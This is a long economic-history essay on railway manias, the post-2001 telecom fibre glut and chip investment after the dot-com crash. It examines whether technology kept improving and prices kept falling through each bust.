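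Railway companies that acquired other lines in the 1840s did not get bargains. They often leased a smaller line by guaranteeing its shareholders a fixed dividend, which they had to pay even when the line earned less. Odlyzko notes that the shareholders of acquired lines did very well in almost all cases, as did holders of bonds and of preference shares, which receive a fixed dividend before ordinary shares do. The ordinary shareholders of the acquiring companies bore the loss.

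In the 1860s promoters turned such takeovers into a business. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes how they would obtain permission for a line linking two established railways and then invite both to bid for it. Each company feared losing traffic if the other bought the line.

After a crash, railways sold for much less. The Cork and Youghal Railway in Ireland had cost £926,000 on paper, much of it in Lloyd's bonds issued through a financier who had already been bankrupt once. The Great Southern and Western Railway bought it in 1866 for £310,000, which Odlyzko thinks may have been close to what the line should have cost.

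Control could also change at a company that survived. The London, Brighton and South Coast Railway had been paying dividends it had not earned, and in 1867 its shareholders forced out the whole board. The new managers stopped dividends on ordinary shares and raised cash by selling new shares at a 55 percent discount. Existing shareholders bought all of them, and those who could afford to buy made a good profit when the company recovered some years later.

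### Could Britain have had the same railways for less?

The usual defence of the manias is that investors lost money but the country gained a railway network. Mark Casson, an economist at the University of Reading, tested how much of that network the country needed by designing an alternative for 1914. Great Britain then had about 20,000 miles of railway, and he concluded that 13,000 miles could have provided an equivalent service. Because some places would have needed more facilities, he estimated that construction costs would have been only about 25 percent lower. Odlyzko estimated that this saving was worth around 15 percent of a year's GDP.

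Casson (2005), in *The evolution of the British railway network, 1825-1914*, blames rivalry between towns, which distorted the choice of routes, and between companies, whose tactics undermined many worthwhile independent schemes. He later argued that Britain could have avoided most of the waste with a modest change of policy in 1845. A department of the Board of Trade had been reviewing railway proposals for Parliament for about a year when the government ended this role, which Casson thinks it should have strengthened.

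Odlyzko accepts the estimate of waste, and railway experts made similar ones at the time. In 1853 Samuel Laing, a railway chairman who had worked in that department, thought that about 25 percent of the money had been wasted. The engineer Robert Stephenson gave figures from 14 percent to about 25 percent over the next few years. But Odlyzko doubts that planners would have avoided the waste, because he thinks planners in 1845 shared the investors' mistakes. Most people wanted "direct lines" that ran as straight as possible between big cities and missed the towns in between, where much of the traffic turned out to be. The prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, strongly supported them. John Hawkshaw, a leading engineer, told colleagues in 1852 that government planning would have produced "rigid unbending straight lines".

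The department was also poorly equipped to design a network, because it had no railway engineers and could only judge schemes that promoters brought to it. Parliament approved 49 percent of the schemes its committees considered in 1845, with the department's advice, and 49 percent in 1846, without it. Odlyzko says Parliament departed from the advice only occasionally in 1845, while Campbell and Turner say Parliament ignored more than a third of the recommendations.

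Odlyzko's case against planning is persuasive about 1845 but weaker as a general defence of the manias. Part of his evidence is that none of the eminent engineers at Hawkshaw's meeting is recorded as disagreeing, but engineers who had built the existing network had little reason to wish the government had designed it. He also concedes that Parliament could have prevented some of the waste later in the century, when people understood railway traffic better. Even so, a cheaper network may not have been possible. Odlyzko suggests that if investors in the 1860s had understood their prospects, they would have built very little, and the country would have had to find another way to pay for the lines it wanted.

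### The United States after 1873 and 1893

American railroads are a harder test because they relied more on debt. Odlyzko notes that large parts of the industry went through bankruptcy several times during the 19th century. After the panic of 1873, new track fell nearly 80 percent, from about 7,500 miles in 1872 to about 1,600 in 1875. British openings fell by almost the same percentage between 1848 and 1851. Yet the American network grew from about 53,000 miles in 1870 to about 93,000 in 1880.

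The panic of 1893 caused more failures. By mid-1894, receivers appointed by courts to run insolvent companies were in charge of about 40,000 miles of railroad, nearly a quarter of the US total. Most trains kept running while creditors and shareholders fought over who would own the reorganised companies.

The United States also has the freight price data that Britain lacks. The average charge for carrying a ton one mile fell from about 1.9 cents in 1870 to 1.2 cents in 1880. Deflation explains much of that drop, since wholesale prices fell by about a quarter. It does not explain the fall from about 0.94 cents in 1890 to 0.73 cents in 1900, because wholesale prices ended that decade about where they had started. Railroads were replacing iron rails with steel and running heavier trains, and the downward trend in charges continued despite a wave of bankruptcies. Because these figures are ten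 years apart, they could still miss a pause of two or three years after each panic.

### How far the railway case reaches

Each of the first two British railway manias influenced the next, so the three are not independent cases. Investors rushed into railways in the 1840s because the 1830s lines had been profitable, and financiers in the 1860s hid the risks because people remembered the 1840s mania. If the depression of the early 1840s had lasted longer, the later manias might have taken a different form or never happened.

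Rapid economic growth also greatly helped the recovery from the 1840s bust. From about 1850, Britain grew unusually fast for more than two decades, which contemporaries attributed to railways, free trade and new gold from California and Australia. Railways contributed to that growth and benefited from it. The history of one country cannot separate the two effects or show how the network would have developed if investors had spent the same money more slowly.

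Railway infrastructure also lasted long enough for demand to catch up. Revenue per mile did not return to its 1845 level until 1856, but the track, tunnels and land from the boom still had decades of use left. The American lines had the same advantage, so they cannot show what would happen to an industry whose equipment wears out or becomes obsolete before demand recovers.

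## The telecom fibre overbuild after 2001

Optical fibre offers better evidence than the railways on whether a technology's best achievable performance keeps improving after a crash, because engineers have presented their best results at annual conferences since the 1970s. After the telecom crash of the early 2000s, traffic kept growing and prices fell faster than before, but the most data anyone could send down a single fibre grew much more slowly for several years.

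### How a fibre link works

To build a long-distance route, a company digs a trench, lays ducts in it and pulls a cable through one of them. The cable can contain scores of fibres, which are strands of very clear glass. Extra strands cost little while the trench is open, so builders often put in more than they need. The spare strands stay dark until someone installs the equipment to send light through them.

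A laser and a modulator at one end of a working fibre strand turn data into pulses of infrared light, and a detector at the other end turns the pulses back into an electrical signal. The light fades as it travels and must be boosted every 50 to 100 kilometres. Until the 1990s, equipment at each of these points had to convert the light into an electrical signal and retransmit the signal with another laser.

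Engineers already knew how to send several wavelengths (in effect, colours) of light down one strand, each carrying its own data. This technique, called wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM), saved little money at first because every wavelength needed its own converter at every stop. Alferness, in *The Evolution of Optical Communications Networks since 1990*, describes how the optical amplifier changed this. The amplifier, a short length of fibre containing the element erbium, strengthens all the wavelengths at once without converting any of them.

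The capacity of a route is therefore a simple product:

capacity = lit strands × wavelengths per strand × data rate per wavelength

The owner of a fibre route can light more strands, put more wavelengths on each strand, or send more data on each wavelength, all without digging. Suppose a company has lit one strand with eight wavelengths, each carrying 2.5 gigabits (billion bits) a second, like the first commercial WDM systems of the mid-1990s. The route carries 20 gigabits a second. If the company lights ten strands with 80 wavelengths each, and each wavelength carries 10 gigabits a second, the same route carries 8,000 gigabits a second.

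Network operators can usually add capacity most cheaply by putting more wavelengths on a strand that is already lit. Faster wavelengths may need only new transmitters and receivers, since the amplifiers work at almost any data rate. Lighting a dark strand requires a new chain of amplifiers. Geoff Bennett of the equipment maker Infinera told *Communications of the ACM* that these are "not that expensive", whereas laying new fibre is "literally the last resort".

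### The forecast that traffic would double every 100 days

Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They argue that earlier changes in technology and regulation are essential to understanding both. Optical amplifiers had made capacity much cheaper, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened US phone markets to new competitors. These changes made forecasts of demand very uncertain, and the forecasts turned out to be badly wrong.

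The best-known error was the claim, associated with WorldCom and its internet subsidiary, UUNet, that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew more than twelvefold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then researchers at AT&T, estimated that traffic on US internet backbones, the main long-distance links, grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996, close to the claimed rate. It then went back to roughly doubling each year, as it had in the early 1990s.

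By their estimates, the backbones carried 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes in December 1997 and 20,000 to 35,000 in December 2000, about eight times as much. Growth at the famous rate would have multiplied traffic by almost 2,000, so a company that planned for that rate in 1997 would have expected nearly 250 times as much traffic as arrived.

People in a position to know better repeated the claim. The chairman of the London Internet Exchange, where networks connect to one another, said in March 2000 that its traffic doubled every hundred days or so. The exchange's own statistics showed that, over the previous year, traffic had taken more than 200 days to double. Reed Hundt, a former head of the US telecom regulator, wrote that data traffic in 1999 was doubling every 90 days. Odlyzko later asked network engineers what they had believed during the bubble, and they gave many different accounts of what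 had been happening.

Even an accurate traffic forecast would not have prevented a glut, because the amount of data each fibre could carry was rising so quickly. *Growth in the "New Economy"*, a study of US bandwidth in the 1990s, describes a Nortel system, due to ship in volume in late 2000, that could send 560 gigabits a second down one fibre for 3,600 kilometres. Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates imply that all US long-distance traffic at the end of that year, including phone calls, averaged roughly 250 to 310 gigabits a second. That average would have fitted on a single fibre, although a real network needs many routes and enough capacity for busy hours.

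The amount of fibre in the ground was growing less dramatically. US fibre mileage, which counts every strand separately, grew about 25 percent a year at the start of the 1990s and 18 percent a year by the end of the decade. Local phone companies owned about two thirds of it and had slowed their building. The rush was among their new competitors and on long-distance routes, where several companies often dug along the same streets. Gerena reported for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond in 2003 that Washington's mayor had stopped companies from opening more trenches because the work was disrupting traffic and business.

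### How spending fell

The telecom industry had accumulated more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide, according to Noam (2006). Its shares lost $4 trillion in value, and network companies halved their capital investment. Global Crossing, which had built undersea and overland cables around the world, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July after an accounting fraud, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history. Noam writes that the industry stabilised in 2004.

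Telecom carriers could stop ordering equipment almost at once, unlike the railway companies of the 1840s. Lightwave's *Growth to return to DWDM market in 2002* (2001) forecast that North American sales of new long-distance WDM systems would drop 60 percent in 2001, to about $1.5 billion. Carriers were filling the systems they had bought in the previous two years by buying channel cards, which add wavelengths to an existing system. Card sales were expected to hold roughly steady because rising volumes would offset falling prices.

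Equipment makers were in much more trouble than the networks. Lightwave's *Will dispersion kill next-generation 40-Gbit/sec systems?* describes carriers that filled their 40-wavelength systems to 90 percent of capacity before ordering 160-wavelength ones. Capacity in use kept rising through the bust, but makers of next-generation equipment had to wait for orders.

### Traffic and prices through the bust

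| | Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| US internet traffic | About +100% a year (1997–2000) | About +60% a year (2000–2010) |
| Price of internet transit | −25% a year (1998–2000) | −44% a year (2000–2003), −36% a year (2003–2010) |
| Best commercial capacity of one fibre | About +100% a year (mid-1990s to 2000) | About +32% a year (2000–2013) |
| Best laboratory capacity of one fibre | +61% a year (1996–2001) | +15% a year (2001–2007), +41% a year (2007–2011) |

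Traffic growth slowed but remained very fast. *Challenges and Evolution of Optical Transport Networks* (2010) puts it at close to 60 percent a year over the previous decade, or about a hundredfold in ten years. Estimates vary between networks and countries, and some analysts think the 60 percent rate began in the late 1990s, before the crash, so the crash may not have caused the slowdown.

The share of fibre in use is harder to track, because carriers rarely disclosed it. Estimates at the time often put it below 5 percent for US long-distance fibre. Lightwave's *Cost benefits drive emerging technologies to market* (2002) says only that most of it was unused. The duplicate trenches are better evidence of waste than the unused fibre, since spare strands were cheap and builders had meant some of them for later.

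The effect of the glut is clearest in prices. William Norton, a co-founder of the data-centre company Equinix, collected typical US prices for internet transit, which a network buys from a larger one to reach the rest of the internet. Transit cost about $1,200 a month for each megabit per second in 1998, $675 in 2000, $120 in 2003 and $5 in 2010. These figures came from people in the industry and are rougher than official price statistics, but the 82 percent fall between 2000 and 2003 is too large to be explained by imprecise measurement. The prices also reflect cheaper routers and changes in how networks connected to one another.

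Prices also fell faster than they had during the boom, when carriers were buying far more new equipment. A carrier with idle capacity gains from any sale that covers the cost of carrying the extra traffic, even if the price would never pay for the cable, so several such carriers on the same route will undercut each other. Such price cuts come from lost profits more than from better technology, and they can happen only once. Prices kept falling by more than a third a year after 2003 because the equipment at the ends of the fibres also kept getting cheaper per unit of data carried.

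### The frontier slowed

Before the crash, the best capacity of one fibre in commercial systems rose from 20 gigabits a second in the mid-1990s to 560 in 2000, roughly doubling each year. *Scaling Optical Fiber Networks* (Winzer, 2015) reports that in 2013 leading suppliers began to offer systems that could reach close to 20 terabits (20,000 gigabits) a second, which means growth of about 32 percent a year since 2000. The comparison is rough and overstates the later growth, because the 2013 systems reached that capacity over about 1,000 kilometres, and signals that travel further can carry less.

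Specialists looking back on the period found a similar slowdown. Essiambre and Tkach (2012), in *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks*, calculated that the capacity of a fibre had grown 10,000-fold in three decades but only tenfold, or about 26 percent a year, in the last of them. Peter Winzer, who worked on optical transmission at Nokia Bell Labs, told Tyrrell in *Q&A: supporting massive network traffic growth* that capacity had grown 100 percent a year in the 1990s and about 20 percent a year over the decade before the interview. The interview dates from about 2017, so the slower decade he described began several years after the crash.

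Laboratory records show more precisely when progress slowed. Researchers first sent one terabit a second down a single fibre in 1996, and a team at NEC reached 10.9 terabits in early 2001, just as the industry was collapsing. By 2007 the record had little more than doubled, to 25.6 terabits, which was about a quarter of the earlier rate of progress. It passed 100 terabits in 2011.

Some accounts by engineers leave out this pause. *Space Division Multiplexing in Optical Fibres* (Richardson, Fini and Nelson, 2013) describes a tenfold increase in capacity every four years over four decades, and plots laboratory results along that trend. Alferness, looking at similar experiments, gives a much slower rate of a hundredfold every ten years. Neither average fits the period around the crash, as a forty-year trend can easily hide six slow years. At Richardson and colleagues' rate, the record would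 have grown more than 5,000-fold between 1996 and 2011, but it grew about a hundredfold.

### Physical limits or lost research

Robert Tkach of Bell Labs wrote in *Scaling Optical Communications for the Next Decade and Beyond* (2010) that interest and investment in long-distance optics had diminished since the collapse, largely because the systems carriers already owned had such enormous capacity. Each system could carry about as much as the whole network's traffic, so nobody needed a better one.

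Other evidence from the time supports this. Noam says telecom research and development "withered". Lightwave reported in December 2002 that many companies had scaled back work on 40-gigabit wavelengths, four times faster than the best in common use, because carriers weren't buying. In 2006, *Capacity Demand and Technology Challenges for Lightwave Systems* called for an urgent revival of basic research on optical components.

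Research continued, however. *Optical networking state-of-the-art report* (Hecht, 2001) described impressive engineering advances during the year that the industry "ran full-speed off the cliff". At a European conference in September 2002, four teams reported sending more than a terabit a second over at least 1,000 kilometres. Companies also shifted their effort towards cheaper equipment, a kind of progress that the best capacity of a single fibre does not measure. One product that attracted interest in 2002 spaced its wavelengths about 25 to 50 times further apart than long-distance systems did. Fewer wavelengths fitted on each fibre, but the lasers no longer needed cooling, and developers expected the equipment at each end to cost about a third as much.

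The case for physical limits starts from a result by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The maximum data rate C of a channel is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the range of frequencies available, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. Because of the logarithm, extra power brings less and less. A signal 15 times as strong as the noise can carry 4 bits a second for each hertz of frequency range, but 8 bits would require a signal 255 times as strong. Fibre has a further problem. Strong light changes the optical properties of the glass and distorts the signals, so beyond a certain point more power makes things worse. Richardson and colleagues put the resulting limit for a standard fibre at around 100 terabits a second.

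This limit was too far away to explain why the slowdown began. Nortel's system of 2000 reached less than 1 percent of it, and the laboratory record of 2007 reached about a quarter. But if the laboratory record had kept growing by 61 percent a year after 2001, it would have reached the limit of 100 terabits by the end of 2005, so the old trend could not have continued much longer on standard fibre, however much companies spent.

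A technical limit explains the early slowdown in capacity growth better than the crash does. Most of the gain in the 1990s came from adding wavelengths, but a modern system has room for only about 100 of them in the band that ordinary amplifiers cover. After that, engineers had to put more data on each wavelength. Winzer notes that commercial data rates per wavelength had risen by only about 20 percent a year, both before and after the crash. Once the band was nearly full, growth in total capacity would have dropped towards 20 percent a year even in a healthy market.

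The next large improvement, the coherent receiver, also depended on another industry, chip making. Older receivers detected only whether light was present, while coherent receivers measure the light wave itself, including its timing, so each pulse can carry several bits. Researchers had studied the idea in the 1980s and dropped it when optical amplifiers arrived. They returned to it in the 2000s, once chip makers could supply processors fast enough to decode the signals, and coherent receivers reached the market in about 2010. More money for optics after 2001 might have brought them to market sooner, but probably not as early as 2002.

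The crash and the end of the easy gains came within a few years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Lost research probably explains part of the pause between 2001 and 2007, when carriers had little reason to pay for better equipment and fibre was still far from its capacity limit. Lost research cannot explain why Winzer found growth of only about 20 percent a year in the decade to 2017, long after the industry had recovered. The fibre case contradicts the claim that a technology's frontier keeps advancing regardless of a bust, but it doesn't show that the bust caused most of the slowdown.

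Users hardly noticed at first that transmission capacity was improving more slowly, because the installed systems had so much room. The slowdown mattered more once those systems filled up. *From Scaling Disparities to Integrated Parallelism* (2017) warned that transport networks could fall behind demand by a factor of about four every five years, the result of traffic growing by 60 percent a year and capacity by 20 percent. Carriers can make up the difference by lighting more strands, and those with dark fibre left from the boom could do so without digging. But each new strand needs its own equipment, so the cost of carrying a bit falls more slowly.

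### Who bought the networks

Asian buyers acquired some of the largest networks for a few percent of what they had cost. Singapore Technologies Telemedia, owned by Singapore's government, paid $250 million for 61.5 percent of Global Crossing when it left bankruptcy in December 2003. That price valued the whole company's shares at about $407 million, roughly 3 percent of the debt it had owed when it failed. Creditors received most of the remaining shares, and the old shareholders got nothing. Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong had planned to join the purchase but withdrew during a US national security review.

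Tyco, an American conglomerate, had spent around $3 billion on an undersea network that crossed the Atlantic and the Pacific. In 2004 it agreed to sell the network to VSNL, an Indian carrier controlled by the Tata group, for $130 million, about 4 percent of the cost. Reliance, another Indian group, bought FLAG Telecom for about $207 million. FLAG's first cable, from Britain to Japan, had cost about $1.5 billion, and the company had since built others.

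| Network | Earlier cost or debt | Sale price | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Crossing | About $12 billion of debt | $250 million for 61.5% | Singapore Technologies Telemedia |
| Tyco's undersea network | About $3 billion to build | $130 million | VSNL |
| FLAG Telecom | About $1.5 billion for the first cable | About $207 million | Reliance |
| Iridium (satellites) | About $6 billion invested | $25 million | Private investors |

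Iridium, a satellite phone company, sold at the steepest discount, for less than half a percent of the investment that Caslon reports. It failed in 1999, before the wider crash, and its satellites could not be upgraded the way fibre can, by changing the equipment at the ends of the cable.

These are prices for whole companies or networks in distress, and they do not measure what the cables were worth in use. The buyers took on running costs and had to find customers while prices were still falling. McLeodUSA, an American phone company once worth more than $5 billion, filed for bankruptcy in 2002 and again in 2005. Global Crossing did better, and in 2011 Level 3, a rival from the boom that had avoided bankruptcy, agreed to buy it for about $3 billion including debt.

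Many American networks ended up with the local phone companies, which had steady income. WorldCom came out of bankruptcy in 2004 as MCI, and Verizon bought it in early 2006 for about $8.5 billion. By then, most of the new competitors that had dug up streets to challenge the local phone companies had failed or been absorbed. Ownership of the long-distance networks became more concentrated, though internet transit prices kept falling.

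### How long demand took to catch up

How long spare capacity takes to fill depends heavily on how fast traffic grows. If a network has ten times the capacity it needs, traffic that doubles every 100 days fills it in 11 months. Traffic that grows by 60 percent a year takes almost five years to fill it, and nearly ten if the network has a hundred times the capacity it needs. Investors who believed the famous forecast that traffic would double every 100 days could expect even an enormous surplus to fill in a year or two.

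Some analysts still denied in 2002 that there was a glut. *Too Much Fiber?*, in Optics & Photonics News, reported that they expected traffic to double every year for the rest of the decade, which would have multiplied it by 256 in eight years. Growth of 60 percent a year would have multiplied it by about 43. The analysts were right, though, that networks would have plenty of room to grow without new fibre.

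Fibre that carriers had already equipped with electronics filled up first. Tkach wrote in 2010 that systems installed early in the decade were "becoming full now", after about ten years, though busy routes had needed more capacity sooner. Spare fibre lasted longer on some routes. Bennett said in about 2016, some fifteen years after the boom, that there was still "plenty of unlit fiber out there" from it.

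Slow connections to homes were one reason for the wait. In 2002 more than half of South Korean households had broadband, according to a study that Lightwave cites, while the United States was far behind. American phone companies had limited capacity in their local networks, and fibre reached homes in only about 50 places. Investors had overbuilt the long-distance networks, but a household on a dial-up modem could not make much use of a cheap link between New York and London.

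As home connections improved, internet companies could send amounts of video and other data that would have ruined them at 2000 prices. New equipment also increased the capacity of existing fibre. The Southern Cross cable network, which links Australia and New Zealand with the United States, opened during the boom with wavelengths of 2.5 gigabits a second. Lightwave's *Fiber's forward future* (2025) reports that, after several upgrades to the electronics, each wavelength carried one terabit a second by 2025, 400 times as much.

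## Computing and chips after the dot-com collapse

Spending on computer chips collapsed in the same years as spending on optical fibre, and about as deeply. New generations of chips still arrived roughly every two years. Processor speeds rose more slowly, but overheating explains that better than the crash does.

### Who cut spending

Internet companies such as Pets.com account for little of the fall in spending on computing after the crash. No accurate figures exist for their purchases, so Doms estimated them in two ways in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*. Venture capitalists invested nearly $98 billion outside health care and biotechnology in 2000. If the companies they backed spent 5 percent of it on computers, software and communications equipment, the later drop in venture funding explains about 7.5 percent of the $55 billion fall in US business spending on these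 goods between 2000 and 2002. The second estimate, based on employment, gives 13 percent if internet companies spent three times as much per worker as other companies.

Telecom companies mattered far more. Doms attributes over two thirds of the fall in 2001 to them, and nearly all of the smaller fall in 2002. But they mostly bought communications equipment, so ordinary businesses probably made most of the cuts in computer spending.

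| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US business spending on computers | +9.2% | −23.4% | +8.4% | +25.4% |
| Official price of computers, adjusted for quality | −11.1% | −20.6% | −11.8% | −10.1% |
| Computers bought, adjusted for quality | +22.9% | −3.5% | +22.9% | +39.6% |
| Chip makers' capital spending worldwide | About $62 billion | $44.4 billion | $27.7 billion | $29.7 billion |

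Businesses spent 23.4 percent less on computers in 2001, but prices fell almost as much, so the amount of computing they bought fell by only 3.5 percent. By the end of 2003 they were buying about two thirds more computing than three years earlier while spending only 4 percent more. McCarthy (2003), in *Investment Patterns by Type and Industry*, found that US investment in equipment and software of all kinds fell almost 9 percent in 2001, but the stock still grew by nearly 4 percent.

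Chip makers suffered a much deeper slump. World chip sales fell from a record $204 billion in 2000 (The Register, 2001) to $139 billion in 2001 (Vision Systems Design, *SIA reports $139 billion in sales for 2001 global chip market*). Gartner, a research firm that keeps a separate count, put sales at $153.4 billion in 2002 and forecast 8.9 percent growth for 2003 (Vision Systems Design, *Semiconductor industry will see growth in second half of 2003*, 2003).

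Chipmakers' capital spending fell by more than half in two years. By Gartner's figures, it dropped 28.9 percent in 2001 (Vision Systems Design, *Gartner Dataquest says 2002 marks the beginning of the road to recovery*, 2002) and another 37.9 percent in 2002 (The Register, *Chip makers' 2003 capex to buck downward trend*, 2003). Spending had jumped 84 percent in 2000 (Vision Systems Design, *Gartner Dataquest forecasts 2001 semiconductor-market decline*), so the 2002 low was only about a fifth below the 1999 level. Spending recovered to about $46 billion in 2004, based on figures in Design & Reuse's *Worldwide Semiconductor Capital Equipment Spending to Decline by 15 Percent in 2005*.

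Sales of chip-making machinery fell even faster than sales of chips. They dropped 41 percent in 2001, according to Semiconductor Digest (2002), and another 30.4 percent in 2002, according to Gartner figures reported in Singer's *Chip Making Equipment Sales Slide* (2003).

### New generations kept arriving

Each generation of chip technology shrinks the smallest feature on a chip to about 70 percent of its previous width. A component then takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so about twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon. This regular doubling is the basis of Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore.

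Engineers name chip generations by feature width in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2020) dates Intel's generations and compares the manufacturing cost histories that Intel showed investors in 2012 and 2015.

| Generation | Intel's first product | Yearly change in cost per transistor (2012 version) | Yearly change in cost per transistor (2015 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
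| 180 nm | 1999 | −23% | – |
| 130 nm | 2001 or 2002 | −32% | – |
| 90 nm | Early 2004 | −32% | −12% |
| 65 nm | Early 2006 | −30% | −16% |
| 45 nm | Late 2007 | −28% | −18% |
| 32 nm | Early 2010 | −18% | −14% |
| 22 nm | Spring 2012 | −18% | −13% |
| 14 nm | Mid-2014 | – | −19% |
| 10 nm | Late 2019 | – | −10% (projected) |

The slump could have delayed Intel's 90 nm generation by up to a year. Flamm dates the previous generation to early 2001 in one table and to 2002 in another, so the gap before 90 nm was either three years or two. Intel was also moving to larger wafers, the silicon discs from which it cuts chips, and that alone could have caused a delay. Any delay was temporary, since new generations arrived every 2.2 years on average between 1997 and 2004 and every 2.1 years over the following decade.

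Flamm suggests that Intel's two cost histories differ so much because the company probably stopped counting the transistors on its actual chips and instead used a theoretical measure of how tightly transistors could fit. In the 2012 version, costs fell as fast during the slump as just before it, and the decline slowed only with the 32 nm generation. The 2015 version does not go back far enough to show whether the slump made a difference.

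Other measures of density also kept rising quickly. Doms reports that the number of transistors on an Intel processor grew by almost 60 percent a year between 1997 and early 2004, compared with 32 percent a year over the previous 12 years. The amount of data that fitted on a given area of hard disk had doubled every year since 1997.

Chip makers kept up this pace while putting a smaller share of their sales into capital spending. Averaged over five years, that share fell from 29 percent in 2000 to 18 percent in 2012, according to SemiWiki.

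### Speed and the heat limit

Growth in processor performance held up less well than growth in density. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports that scores on a standard set of test programs rose about 60 percent a year in the 1990s, 41 percent a year from 2000 to 2004 and 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. Flamm finds an even sharper slowdown, to between 17 and 25 percent a year after 2005.

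The slowdown began at about the time of the crash, but heat was probably the main cause. For decades, transistors had switched faster and used less power as they shrank. In theory, a transistor 30 percent shorter could run about 40 percent faster on half the power. By 2003 or 2004, further increases in clock speed (the number of basic steps a processor takes each second) needed disproportionately more power, and densely packed chips could not get rid of the heat without expensive cooling. Clock speeds stalled at around 4 billion steps a second.

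Intel and its competitors instead put several processors, called cores, on each chip. This helps only with work that a program can divide among them, a limit known as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

where p is the share of the work that can be divided and n is the number of cores. If 90 percent of a program can be divided, four cores run it 3.1 times as fast as one, and no number of cores can make it ten times as fast.

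Performance growth slowed further after spending recovered, which suggests that the crash was not the main cause of the slowdown. Research budgets also held up better than in telecoms. Doms cites official figures showing that US chip companies raised their own research spending from $12.8 billion in 2000 to $14.2 billion in 2001. Listed US companies as a whole then cut research by perhaps 4 percent in 2002 and a little more in 2003.

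### The dispute over prices

Official figures show computer prices falling 21 percent a year from 1995 to 2000 and 14.3 percent a year over the next three years. Doms found the slower decline puzzling, since weak demand usually pushes prices down. But the late 1990s were unusual, and the later rate was close to the 14.8 percent a year of the early 1990s.

For processors, economists agree that prices fell quickly through the slump. They disagree about the following decade, mainly because of how they measure quality.

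The official index for processors appears to follow the price of each existing model over time. This worked while Intel cut the price of older chips as better ones came out. Every desktop processor that Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, but only about a fifth of those introduced from 2010 to 2012 did. If an old chip stays at $300 and Intel introduces another at $300 that is 50 percent faster, the index does not change, although the price of a given amount of performance has fallen by a third.

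Byrne and colleagues therefore compared different chips by their performance. For each pair of neighbouring years they fitted the equation

ln P = a + b ln S + dD

where P is a chip's price, S is its test score, and D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The number d gives the change in price for chips of equal performance. Because Intel's list prices for older chips might not match what customers paid, they preferred to use only the prices from each chip's first year on sale.

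| Processor price index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% a year | −26% | −6% |
| Byrne and colleagues, by test scores | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Byrne and colleagues, by technical features | −41% | −18% | −14% |

Their yearly estimates suggest that prices for equal performance fell about 62 percent in 2001, 27 percent in 2002, 26 percent in 2003 and 47 percent in 2004. Each estimate rests on fewer than 80 price observations, so the slower declines in 2002 and 2003 may not be real.

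Flamm argues that an equation for chip prices needs more than test scores, because a chip's price also depends on what it costs to make, which varies with features such as the number of cores and built-in memory. In a simulated market where quality-adjusted prices fell by $10, an equation that used only speed put the fall at $75. Flamm also cites Sawyer and So, who added technical features to the test scores and found much slower declines. They noted that Byrne and colleagues' preferred index leaves out the period after a chip's first year, when Intel sells most of its chips.

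Flamm's own index, based on technical features, falls about 50 percent a year from late 2001 to early 2004, then 10 percent a year until the start of 2006, and 35 percent a year over the next three years. From late 2010 to mid-2014 it falls by less than 4 percent a year.

Byrne and colleagues object that indexes based on technical features imply that chips barely improved after 2004, even though their test scores kept rising. A rough calculation from their data supports a position between the two. The average list price of newly introduced chips fell 11 percent a year between 2000 and 2013. With performance growing 29 percent a year, the price of a given amount of performance fell about 31 percent a year. With Flamm's lower estimates of performance growth, the decline would be 24 to 29 percent a year.

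Their preferred index falls faster than this partly because customers valued speed highly. In their equations for the years after 2004, a chip that was 10 percent faster sold for over 20 percent more, so the index counts a 10 percent gain in speed as a gain in quality of over 20 percent.

The dispute matters more for the years after the bust than for the effect of the bust itself. All the indexes that Byrne and colleagues compare fell by at least 40 percent a year between 2000 and 2004. The decline in Flamm's index slowed sharply only from early 2004, when chip makers' spending was already recovering. If Byrne and colleagues are right, the price trend continued through both the slump and the heat limit. If the trend did break in 2004, as Flamm's index suggests, heat, rising manufacturing costs and weaker competition for Intel are more likely causes than the bust.

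Memory chip prices kept falling through the slump, but more slowly than before. In Flamm's figures, four Korean and Japanese price indexes fell by 24 to 32 percent a year between late 1999 and early 2005, compared with 33 to 46 percent in the late 1990s.

### Why leading firms kept investing

Chip makers could cut back on expansion and still invest in newer technology. They had begun to order less equipment for extra capacity and more for newer technology by 2000, according to Vision Systems Design. In 2003 they favoured machinery for the larger wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of the previous size and lower the cost of each chip. Such equipment can be worth buying even in a weak market, especially if competitors are buying it.

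During the 1990s, AMD took less and less time to match Intel's best processors. Intel responded by releasing new chips more often, but AMD still put two cores on a single piece of silicon before Intel did, in 2005.

Chip companies also planned years ahead and were used to slumps. Since the 1990s an industry roadmap had set out what each generation of chips would require, so that suppliers of machinery, materials and software could have their products ready at the same time. A company that skipped a generation risked falling behind its suppliers and competitors. IC Insights' *Semiconductor Industry Capex Forecast to Slump in 2019 and 2020* (2019) counts six periods since 1983 when the industry's capital spending fell by at least 10 percent, and a surge followed each one before 2010.

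The largest firms still had income to invest. Intel's revenue fell only 3.1 percent in 2002, and strong memory sales made Samsung the second-largest chip maker, according to Vision Systems Design's *Preliminary statistics show semiconductor market to increase slightly in 2002*. Samsung planned to raise its capital spending by more than 50 percent in 2003, and Japanese firms were expected to raise theirs by up to 30 percent. US firms cut their capital spending by nearly $8 billion over 2002 and 2003, about 70 percent of all cutbacks, according to Vision Systems Design's *Strategic Marketing Associates forecasts semiconductor capital spending to rise worldwide* (2003).

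Demand for chips was also broader than demand for business computers. By 2003, according to Vision Systems Design, customers were buying almost as many chips as in 2000 but paying much less in total.

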